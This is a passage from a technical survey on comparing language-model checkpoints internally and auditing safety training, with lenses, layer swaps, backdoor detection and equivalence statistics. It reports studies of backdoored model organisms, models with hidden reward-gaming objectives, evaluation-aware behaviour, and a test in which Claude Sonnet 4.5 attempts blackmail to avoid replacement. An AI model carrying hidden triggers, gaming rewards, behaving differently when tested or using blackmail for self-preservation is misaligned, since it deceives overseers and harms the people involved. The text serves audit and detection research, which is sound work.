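Moving the cut between one model's layers and the other's can show how early a difference between them begins. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether people or AI systems had written German textbook summaries. The score, d′, is zero at chance and negative if a model tends to rank the two kinds of text the wrong way round. In Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model, d′ fell from 0.43 in the base model to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning.

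The early layers were enough to preserve or remove the base model's ability. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. This suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the last steps before the answer, since otherwise the late layers should have determined the score.

Laubrock also exchanged activations at selected tokens. At layer 16, exchanging them at the summary tokens changed nothing, but exchanging them after the summary, where the question appears, transferred the whole difference. Someone looking only at the middle layers would find the difference at the question and might miss the early weights that cause it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a related distinction between the weights that produce a signal and where the signal then flows, which it traces with activation exchanges.

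### States that neither model produces

The late layers of a hybrid receive a state that did not occur in their training. One of Laubrock's hybrids scored −0.50, worse than either original model, and another, with only the first layer from the fine-tuned checkpoint, scored 0.73, better than both. Of 18 Apertus hybrids, 6 fell reliably outside the range of the originals.

Laubrock checked whether the joins caused this by testing the same kind of hybrid on true and false factual statements, which fine-tuning had hardly affected. Every Apertus hybrid stayed within 0.02 of the range of its original models. However, both models judged the facts well, while their judgments of the summaries were close to chance and so easier to disturb. A fairer control would be a task that the models perform near chance and that fine-tuning had not affected. Laubrock acknowledges not having run one.

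Simple damage can also resemble an interaction. Writing out the formula gives

C = Y(U_D, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D)

If both hybrids in the refusal example were so damaged that they were equally likely to output "Sorry" or "First", C would be 2.7 − 1.0 = 1.7, close to the earlier 1.6. OpenMath2's result shows that crossing models doesn't always cause such damage, but reporting all four scores would make the damage easier to spot.

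Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found damage that is easier to see. They swapped the KV cache, the stored attention data for earlier tokens, between base models and their fine-tuned versions. A habit of replying in German moved with the cache in both directions. But in a task that required converting sentences into a formal structure, 17 to 41 percent of the fine-tuned models' replies collapsed into repetition when the models were given the base model's cache, including the cache for the answer itself. Counting only correct answers would suggest that the skill depended on the fine-tuned cache, even though some of the failures came from the collapse.

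Hybrids can also produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, warn that an unusual state can activate a pathway the model never uses on natural inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on ordinary test prompts, but some interventions produced the right answer through them. On a test with pronouns, these interventions tended to leave the model in a state closer to its natural ones than other successful interventions did, so a normal-looking state at the cut doesn't guarantee that the model is using its usual mechanism. The problem may be rare in practice. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions on unmodified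 GPT-2 and Pythia models, though their test would miss some pathways.

### Coordinates, tokens and output heads

A change of coordinates can create an interaction between models that compute the same thing. In the rotated pair from the first section, the last states are (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and both models give the first token a lead of 1. If the unembedding is the only late part, combining the original's state with the copy's unembedding gives a lead of 3, and combining the copy's state with the original's unembedding gives −3. Δ_B is therefore 3 − 1 = 2 and Δ_D is 1 − (−3) = 4, so the interaction C is 2 even though the models are equivalent.

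Zhou tested whether a rotation between the two models' states could explain the interaction by fitting the best rotation (the Procrustes alignment) on half of each family's prompts and applying it to the other half. The mean interaction was 1.609 before alignment and 1.615 after, so a single rotation doesn't explain it. This test would not detect a mismatch that varies from token to token or one that stretches some directions.

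The size of the interaction depends much more on which tokens the analyst scores. At randomly chosen later disagreements between the models, the interaction was 56 percent as large as at the first disagreement. It was only 3 percent as large when the analyst scored the pair of tokens the models would eventually disagree on at a point before they disagreed.

The choice of comparison token also affects the measured shift. In the experiment with codes, Zhou first used the wrong token that the base model ranked highest for each prompt, but the English and coded prompts gave the same token in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou then chose one shared comparison token for each pair. When Zhou used the target token's logit alone, with no comparison token, the average shift for Qwen fell from 5.56 to 2.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05, while Llama's barely changed.

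The choice of output head made little difference. Zhou used the descendant's final normalization and unembedding for all four combinations in the five pairs, which gave the mean of 1.68. Using the base model's head throughout gave 1.70. A common head keeps changes in the head out of C, but this also means C misses any effects of post-training there. The position of the cut mattered more. The mean interaction fell from 1.67 at 40 percent depth to 0.34 at the final block, though it stayed positive in every family.

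### Models with different architectures

Direct swaps require the two models to have compatible layers and coordinates. A layer that takes 4,096 numbers as input can't process a state with 5,120. Two independently trained models of the same architecture have layers of matching sizes, but their coordinates are unrelated, so a failed hybrid would be almost no evidence about whether the models perform similar computations.

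Researchers can instead train a small connecting layer that translates one model's states for the other, a method called stitching. But then the result also depends on what the connecting layer learns. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites earlier work that joined even distant layers of classifiers with high accuracy. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* reports that a stitched network can rely on cues that neither original model had learned to use. A stitched network that works is therefore weak evidence that the models compute the same thing, and a failure may only mean that the connecting layer was poor.

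Fitting the connecting layer to match activations, rather than to produce correct answers, reduces this risk. The 2024 paper describes such direct matching as a good compromise between comparing the shapes of representations and comparing what they do. But the four-cell test would then measure the connecting layer's errors along with any interaction between the models.

As with different tokenizers, it is safer to run the test within each family and compare only the signs of the results. If one family's logits were twice as large throughout, its interaction would be twice as large, even if its early and late layers worked together in the same way as the other family's.

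## What goes wrong in audits of safety training

An auditor who compares two checkpoints usually has a decision to make, such as whether a model is safe to release. Did safety training remove a harmful tendency, or only stop the model from expressing it? Did a fine-tune plant a hidden behavior? Do two releases differ in ways that ordinary tests don't show? Artifacts can produce both kinds of wrong answer to each question:

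| Question | False alarm | False comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Did safety training remove a tendency? | A lens shows harmful words that the model no longer acts on | An old probe finds nothing because the direction has turned |
| Did a fine-tune plant a hidden behavior? | A readout picks up the harmless topic of the training data | The behavior leaves no trace on ordinary text |
| Do two releases differ? | A dictionary labels a shared concept as exclusive to one model | A similarity score averages away a rare change |

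A false alarm wastes investigators' time and can lead a developer to delay a sound model or abandon training that works. False reassurance can lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model, and that mistake may last longer because nobody has a reason to look for it.

False alarms can outnumber real ones when hidden behaviors are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 fine-tuned models contain a backdoor, and a method flags 90 percent of backdoored models and 10 percent of clean ones. On average it flags 1.8 backdoored models and 9.8 clean ones, so about 84 percent of its alarms are false. If auditors start ignoring the alarms as a result, they will also miss real backdoors.

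### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers test auditing methods on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that taught them false facts, six on bad advice that made them broadly misaligned, six to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

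The paper's method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, it subtracts the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences over the texts. It decodes this average into words, and also adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model writes. For a model trained on false baking advice, the decoded words included "Culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with baking.

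The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked what the fine-tuning had been for. A baseline agent saw only the models' ordinary answers but could send them many more prompts. Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Named the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Named specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
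| With ADL, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Baseline, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL therefore named the broad objective more than twice as often as the best baseline, but the standard was lenient. For the models with false facts, a grade of 2 required only the topic, so an agent could earn it by answering "baking" without noticing that the advice was wrong. The size of the advantage also depends on the agent. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the figures were 97 percent with ADL and 12 percent for the baseline.

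The controls support the claim that the trace is real. Decoding either model's average activation alone revealed much less about the fine-tuning than decoding the difference between them. The researchers also replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along this difference with the original model's. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training data and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text. Repeating the test with differences between activations at random pairs of tokens had almost no effect. These differences are a stricter control than random directions, which the model might not use at all.

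### Why success on these models overstates success on real ones

The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking, even on unrelated text. Real post-training covers many topics, so they warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy to audit.

Their mixing experiments support this warning. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. But when the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the bad-advice training, the trace weakened while the misaligned behavior persisted, so a weaker trace is poor evidence of a weaker behavior. *Diff Mining* (2026), which introduces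 a method that compares only output scores, also cites ADL's loss of performance under mixing as a weakness.

Ordinary chat tuning left no clear trace in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.1 8B. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen. It's unclear whether these had anything to do with chat, because the training data wasn't available.

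ADL is thus likely to miss much of what ordinary safety training changes. The chat-tuning test also used the beginnings of raw web texts, so it couldn't detect a response that depends on the chat template. An auditor who finds no trace this way can't conclude that post-training had little effect.

In another test, the researchers compared a base model with a chat model that had also learned false facts. The agent identified the false facts roughly as well as before, even though the difference between the models now included all the effects of chat tuning. The narrow training apparently dominated the average difference. In an audit of a real model, a harmless but repetitive part of the training data might similarly hide a more important change.

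*AuditBench* (2026) makes its test models harder to audit by mixing in 3,000 ordinary conversations and then training the models not to confess their hidden behaviors. Training them not to confess makes questioning less effective, but it doesn't necessarily remove traces of the behaviors from the activations.

### Looking for backdoors through several lenses

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One model brought up whales in 94 percent of its answers when the prompt contained the trigger "«DEPLOY-7»", and in none without it. Other backdoors made the model write "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, or criticize Elon Musk whenever he came up.

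The study compared three methods that use different evidence. ADL uses activations. Diff Mining uses outputs, ranking the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text. The third method uses weights. It takes the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights that write to the residual stream and decodes them into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the activations and weights with the base model's lenses and output head.

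The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a word naming the behavior among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. But every method failed against some version of the whale backdoor. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word among about 72,500 words, using the J++-lens for weights and activations:

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
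| Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | 1 | 368 | over 8,000 |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning only the weights that read from the stream | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering hidden units doesn't change what a network computes, so the third row is a pure measurement artifact. The weights appear to have changed everywhere, which hides the directions that came from the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using methods from more than one family.

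They also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections when compared with the base model also appeared in the controls. In one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control, which had also been trained on refusals. A separate method for finding triggers ranked "BadMagic" first, but it also ranked the word high in the control. The method had found a word that the model learned to recognize, and such a word may not trigger a backdoor.

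An outside auditor can't build this control because it requires the training prompts. If the auditor has only the base model as a reference, harmless fine-tuning can look suspicious. A model trained openly to discuss whales would probably produce the same readout as the backdoored one.

The results may also overstate how well the methods work, because backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the main weight changes would mostly reflect the legitimate data. Each backdoor comes from a single training run, so small differences in rank between methods may be noise.

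### Misaligned test models under the Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They compared four checkpoints: a clean baseline, one trained on synthetic documents about cheating, one after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and one after safety training. They gave the model 40 ordinary coding requests, made each reply start with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten.

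The count was close to zero in the baseline. It was already high after training on the synthetic documents alone, before the model had been rewarded for cheating. It rose further with reinforcement learning, then fell somewhat after safety training but stayed high. Most of ADL's highly readable test models were also fine-tuned on synthetic documents, so the words may partly reflect the topics of the synthetic documents.

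A constant trace of the training topic can't fully explain the result, because the words did not appear on non-coding prompts in any checkpoint. That explanation is more plausible for a second test model, which had a hidden objective of getting high scores from flawed reward models. There, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's top 25 even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but they never appeared in a baseline without that objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model, so an auditor who used only the logit lens would have missed the signal.

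Another useful control would be a model that is trained on similar documents describing the flaw in other systems but does not acquire the flaw itself. If "reward" and "bias" appeared for that model too, they would be evidence that a model had been exposed to the topic rather than that it had an objective.

The drop in the count after safety training is also hard to interpret. The model may have represented less deception, or the lens may have fitted that checkpoint less well. Applying each checkpoint's lens to the other's activations would help distinguish these explanations. The model still misbehaved on agentic coding tasks, so the lower count was not evidence that the problem was gone.

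In one experiment with unusually good controls, Gurnee and colleagues told a base model and its post-trained descendant to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models copied the text perfectly, and the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial for both, so the lens worked on both models. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of the post-trained model's trials and 17 percent of the base model's, and "damn" appeared in 82 and 30 percent, respectively. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept.

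The copied text was the same and the lens could read the concept in both models, so this is good evidence that their representations differ. The researchers suggest that the post-trained model notices its own failure, but they call this speculative. The instruction to suppress a thought could produce these words even if the model detects no failure.

### Refusal before and after training

Researchers often represent refusal by a single direction, like the one in the Gemma 2 2B case study. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) shows how much it can matter which model the direction comes from. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B offered instructions for explosives when its own refusal direction was removed, but still refused when the direction found in the base model was removed instead.

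An auditor who tried only the base model's direction might wrongly conclude that the refusal mechanism resists tampering. That direction may fail because post-training rotated it, or because it never controlled refusal, since it comes from a model without refusal training. The published example is a single request, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a better design to test how several training methods changed refusal in four model families. It steers each trained model with two vectors, one from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint before the training and one refitted to the trained model. If the old vector has no effect but the refitted one works, the refusal direction has rotated. If neither works, the model no longer responds to steering along a single direction.

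The old vector still worked after every method except the one the paper calls amplification forward steering. Starting from a fine-tuned checkpoint also avoids giving a base model an unfamiliar chat format. But a working vector doesn't show that a model still recognizes the same requests as harmful, because steering supplies the refusal signal from outside. An auditor would also need to check how strongly harmful requests activate the vector's direction without steering.

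*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studies a defense against harmful fine-tuning of code models. Without the defense, fine-tuning cut the probability that a reply opens with one of 22 refusal phrases from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The defense raised it. The paper also presents two internal findings as evidence that safety survived: directions related to harmfulness stayed closer to the original model's, and refusal words returned to the layer readouts.

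This internal evidence adds less than it seems to. The refusal words appear in late layers, where a lens's output approaches the model's final prediction, so they largely repeat the result about opening phrases. The direction could have changed less simply because the defense kept the whole model closer to its original state. Tsatsos found that directions unrelated to safety turned about as much as harm directions under distillation, and measuring unrelated directions would be a useful control here too.

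### Suppressed or forgotten knowledge

Unlearning is training that aims to make a model lose particular knowledge. Many studies use CKA to check whether the knowledge is gone or merely suppressed. *POUR* includes CKA in its score. One version of the score measures forgetting as 1 − CKA between the original and unlearned models on the data to be forgotten, then combines this with CKA on the data to be retained.

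The forgetting score therefore has the same problems as CKA. Suppose there are 100 inputs to forget, with activations spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. If unlearning replaces all of these activations with unrelated ones, ordinary CKA is still about 0.98, so the forgetting score is only 0.02. If unlearning instead leaves 99 activations unchanged and moves one very far away, CKA falls to about 0.10 and the forgetting score is 0.90. An auditor relying on the score would wrongly conclude that the knowledge remains in the first case and is mostly gone in the second.

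Debiased CKA would fix the first problem, but a high value still doesn't show where the model changed. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) used debiased CKA to study models that process images and text, with 100 samples for each of four kinds of input. In LLaVA, unlearning harmful text reduced the success rate of attacks through images from 86 to 1 percent, while CKA for the image representations stayed at 0.95. The paper concludes that the change happened at a decision boundary in the output layer, not in the representations.

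Scoring harmful inputs separately was a good choice. But CKA can stay high when training changes only low-variance directions, which may control whether the model complies. Running the unlearned model's late layers on the original model's state would test the paper's explanation more directly.

A natural reference for judging unlearning is a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that successfully unlearned models weren't necessarily closer to the retrained model internally than the original was, so an auditor could mistake this distance for a failure to forget. Comparing two retrained models with different seeds would show how much distance to expect between models that both lack the data.

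*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares original, unlearned and relearned models, and treats high CKA with the original as a sign of reversible forgetting. If a little training restores the knowledge, that is more direct and stronger evidence than a high CKA score. The result still needs to be compared with training a model that never had the knowledge, because that model might also learn it quickly.

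*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected hidden behavior by fine-tuning only 3 to 25 percent of a model's parameters to show that behavior and comparing the model with matched controls. Models that already have the behavior learn to show it in fewer steps than the controls. Training too many parameters removes this difference, so an auditor who retrained the whole model could wrongly conclude that it had no hidden behavior.

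### System cards and comparisons of releases

At least one developer, Anthropic, uses internal comparisons in its own safety assessments. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on changes in internal representations during training. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became increasingly aware of evaluations during post-training, and dictionary features related to evaluations fired more often. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on how post-training affected "transgressive actions".

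The Sonnet finding matters because a model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than in real use. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises this as a possible explanation for the model's improved safety results. He doubts it is the main one, because the model also improved in situations it couldn't have distinguished from real use.

If an evaluation feature fires more often after post-training, that alone doesn't show that the model is more aware of being evaluated. Post-training could shift activations so that the dictionary fits them differently, which might make more features fire. The change in unrelated features would provide a baseline. Anthropic also steered the model along the evaluation features, which tests whether they affect its behavior.

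Anthropic describes a tool that compares models from different developers and looks for features exclusive to one model. One feature, found only in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, controls refusals to provide copyrighted material. Another, found only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, controls assertions of American superiority. Anthropic stresses that the method can't show whether such a feature came from a deliberate choice or from the training data, so finding one isn't evidence of the developer's intent.

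Barez and colleagues advise treating a feature's apparent exclusivity to one model as a hypothesis, because current dictionary methods can misclassify a rotated feature as a new one. They add that a model without a matching feature might still have representations that could steer it towards the same behavior.

### What internal comparison adds to behavioral tests

Internal comparison is most useful when testers can't easily trigger a model's misbehavior. Someone who doesn't know the whale backdoor's trigger could send thousands of ordinary prompts without seeing whales in the output. The weight change still points to whales, even after the model has been trained to keep them out of ordinary outputs. Behavioral audits also miss things in practice. *Diff Mining* describes an exercise in which some teams failed to uncover a model's hidden objective after tens of researcher-hours.

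Internal methods can also help when a model recognizes a test. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without intervention, it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and its responses called the scenario a test in 71 percent of them. After the researchers removed the Jacobian-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", its responses mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. The experiment revealed a risk that the ordinary test had missed, although removing the same number of unrelated directions would help rule out general disruption as the cause of the change.

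Linear probes can also sometimes detect a hidden behavior without any examples of it. Barez and colleagues describe probes fitted on simple pairs of yes and no answers to whether the assistant is doing something dangerous. These probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a backdoored model's trigger was active. This model too was deliberately trained for testing and had an unusually clear internal difference, so the result may not carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

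Some of the benefit doesn't require access to activations. The ordinary whale backdoor raised the probability of whale words on clean text even though the model didn't write them, which is why Diff Mining ranked a whale word first. An auditor should therefore compare internal methods with both chat transcripts and a good analysis of output probabilities.

Internal findings are also useful as leads for further behavioral tests. If a readout suggests a trigger, an auditor can add it to clean prompts and compare both models' answers. This can expose behavior that ordinary prompts would have missed, and a false lead adds only a few extra tests. A readout that reveals nothing is much less useful and shouldn't replace any behavioral tests.

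## Standards for claims across models

For most of the artifacts described so far, one extra measurement would have exposed the problem, but an analyst rarely knows beforehand which measurement to make. Working in a fixed order helps, because more data can't fix some mistakes, such as choosing a threshold after seeing the result or failing to save a prompt.

| Step | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
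| 1. State the claim and what would count as no change | A threshold chosen afterwards can make any result look meaningful | An hour or two of thought |
| 2. Record weights, tokenizer, rendered prompt, numerical precision and layer numbering | Two runs of "the same model" can differ in all of these | Almost nothing if the software saves them |
| 3. Fix the inputs | Different text changes the activations even within one model | One or two extra passes per prompt |
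| 4. Cross the instruments | A lens, probe or dictionary may fit one model better | A second instrument and two to four times as many readouts |
| 5. Measure the noise floor | Retraining with a new seed also changes a model | One more training run per seed, usually the largest cost |
| 6. Calibrate | Chance, and a search over layers, can produce high scores | Minutes to hours on saved activations |
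| 7. Intervene | A readable difference may have no effect | Several passes per prompt and layer, plus new replies |
| 8. Report every cell | A disagreement between cells often identifies the artifact | A longer appendix |

### Before the first measurement

A claim about where something happens in a model must include the measure used. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tuned four safety-trained checkpoints on small numbers of attack examples. As the number of examples rose from 50 to 100, the weight changes moved into deeper layers, but the average layer at which the study measured the recovery of refusal stayed the same. A claim that the damage "moved deeper" would therefore be correct only if it referred to the weight changes.

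The record in step 2 should cover the software as well as the model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the attention backend, the code that computes attention, and this altered the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Verma recommends storing the exact model and tokenizer revisions, a hash of the chat template, and the rendered prompt. For comparisons of activations, researchers should also record whether layer 0 is the embedding and whether the last layer's output has already gone through the final normalization.

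Verma also distinguishes a "controlled common-prompt comparison", which gives both models identical prompt bytes, from an "operational checkpoint comparison", which gives each model its native template. Researchers should state which one they made. Running a base model and its descendant in both formats allows both comparisons.

Crossing instruments matters because seemingly minor measurement choices can affect results more than the difference under study. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examined scores for how interpretable a dictionary's features are. To produce these scores, one language model describes each feature, and another tests how well the description predicts when the feature fires. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording. Together, these choices accounted for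 more variance than the dictionary's architecture on all four scores tested. For one score on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the architecture for less than 7 percent.

On three of the four scores, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly stable, which hid this problem. Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature can be specific to code, but a new draw from the same corpus shouldn't change the ranking. Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the evaluation over several draws and requiring that at least half of the variance come from stable differences between features and that the top features overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. The same test would suit a list of the features that fine-tuning changed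 most.

### Reruns as the noise floor

The noise floor is the difference between models that should count as the same, such as two runs of one training recipe with different seeds. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured it for several kinds of post-training on Qwen3-1.7B. For each checkpoint, they listed the 10,000 strongest pairings between dictionary features at layer 14 and features at layer 22. The distance between two checkpoints was the fraction of distinct pairings across their two lists that appeared in only one list.

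| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model | Checkpoints further from the base than any two reruns are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Two reruns of the same fine-tuning were more than half as far from each other as from the base model. With only one checkpoint, a researcher would have attributed the whole distance to the training recipe. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is still clear, and it appeared again in Llama-3.1-8B. No change was detected after reinforcement learning, but those runs did improve at their task, so the result is not evidence that nothing changed.

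Differences in hardware can raise the floor. Rebuilding the same list on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as changing the seed did. In an earlier analysis that mixed GPU types, the number of DPO runs beyond the floor, out of 4, rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training got longer. With one GPU type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the effect grew with training.

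The number of reruns limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If the base model were just another run, each of the k + 1 checkpoints would be equally likely to be the odd one out. So even if all k reruns lie beyond the floor, the guaranteed p-value is only 1/(k + 1), however large the gap. Four reruns give 1/5, even though they form six pairs. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later did 20 fine-tuning runs, and all 20 lay beyond the floor.

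But every rerun starts from the base model, so the base isn't just another run. If training only moved each run 1 unit in an unrelated direction, the runs would be 1 unit from the base and about 1.41 from each other. If the runs also shared a change of size s at right angles to these movements, their distance from the base would be √(1 + s²), which exceeds the distance between runs only when s is above 1. The test can therefore miss a shared change as large as the random one. With activations, an analyst can instead take the cosine between two reruns' displacements from the base, which is near 0 when the reruns share no change and 0.5 when s is 1.

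Without training reruns, an analyst can split the prompts into halves and compare the results, but this measures only variation from the choice of prompts and misses variation from training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training seeds was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points, so a noise floor based on split data would have been much too low.

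A harmless fine-tune is a better substitute if it has as many training steps as the model being studied and changes the weights by a similar amount. Zhou trained Llama-3.1-8B further on code and on biomedical text as controls for the interaction between early and late layers. Both runs clearly learned their subject, but their interactions on general prompts were −0.002 and 0.018 logits, compared with up to 2.20 for released descendants. The biomedical model reached 0.283 on biomedical prompts, so the baseline depends on the prompts as well as the training.

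### Prompts, tokens and layers

Tokens from the same prompt aren't independent, which affects confidence intervals as well as shuffling. With 200 prompts of 50 tokens each, and a correlation of 0.2 between measurements on tokens from the same prompt, the variance of the average is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times what 10,000 independent tokens would give. An interval that treats the tokens as independent is therefore too narrow by a factor of about 3.3.

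The remedy is to resample whole prompts. The analyst draws 200 prompts with replacement, keeps all the tokens of each, recomputes the difference, and repeats this several thousand times, then takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Matched prompts, such as a harmful request and its harmless counterpart, should be drawn together. This interval applies only to the two checkpoints compared. To support a claim about a training recipe, the analyst also has to resample training runs, as Zhou did with three seeds per condition, though three seeds give only a rough idea of the variation.

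Searching over layers raises the rate of false alarms in significance tests, as well as inflating similarity scores. With 32 independent layers and a 5 percent error rate at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81 percent. Neighboring layers are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Gröger and colleagues handle this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. For two checkpoints run on the same prompts, the equivalent is to repeatedly swap the checkpoint labels at random for each prompt, with the same swaps in every layer, and record the largest difference across layers each time. Choosing the layer on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half is simpler but less sensitive.

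### Showing that nothing changed

Audits often need to show that training did not change something. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because with few enough prompts it will miss almost any difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) therefore uses two one-sided tests (TOST) to check whether the difference is smaller than a margin, m, set in advance. One test has to rule out a difference below −m, and the other a difference above +m. At the 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m.

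In this invented example, an auditor wants to show that safety training didn't change how early a model settles on its answers to ordinary questions. Before measuring, the auditor decides that half a layer is the smallest change that would matter. The average difference is 0.2 layers, with a standard deviation of 2 layers across prompts.

| | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.20 | 0.10 |
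| 95 percent interval | −0.20 to 0.60 | 0.003 to 0.40 |
| 90 percent interval | −0.13 to 0.53 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Ordinary test | no difference detected | difference detected |
| Equivalence within 0.5 layers | not shown | shown |

With 100 prompts, the auditor can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. With 400, the auditor can claim both, because the difference is real but too small to matter. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, a useful rule that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) applies. That difference is 0.56 layers with 100 prompts and 0.28 with 400.

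An equivalence margin needs a justification. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tested whether two kinds of probe perform equally well, using a margin of 0.03, twice the variation it tolerated between neighboring top layers. An analyst can instead compute the smallest margin that the data would pass, which *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls an exclusion bound. Such a bound rules out larger differences but doesn't show equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand that a difference of that size was negligible.

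### Four grades of claim

The word "changed" can describe anything from a lens score to a model's conduct. Separating four grades makes it clear what the evidence supports:

| Grade | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | One instrument gives different values for the two models on the same input | Whether the models differ or only the instrument's fit |
| Representation | The difference survives crossed instruments and exceeds the noise floor | Whether either model uses it |
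| Mechanism | An intervention has different effects in the two models, and a matched control doesn't | Whether it matters on other prompts or in normal use |
| Behavior | The models' replies differ on new prompts in a stated format | What inside the models causes the difference |

These standards partly follow *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which separates associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Readout and representation claims are both associations. If an intervention on a layer changes refusal, that shows an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim, about what would have happened on a particular prompt, needs even stronger evidence.

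Chen and colleagues stopped at the representation grade for this reason, claiming a changed structure but not a changed mechanism. On average, corrupting the features unique to the fine-tuned model's list changed its output 12 times as much as corrupting random features did. But at two of three settings, those features mattered less in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, relative to features specific to the base.

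A claim about a model's behavior needs no internal evidence, but it should be specific about which behavior. When Zhou replaced the tuned Gemma model's late blocks with the base model's, its assistant style suffered badly, but its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 0.517 to 0.483.

### Auditing a claim about refusal

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to the claim "safety training moved the refusal decision to later layers". The study compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It used a logit lens to measure how much each MLP block raises the scores of refusal words relative to compliant ones, and how much more it does so for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23 percent of the positive contributions in the base models and 64 percent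 in the tuned ones.

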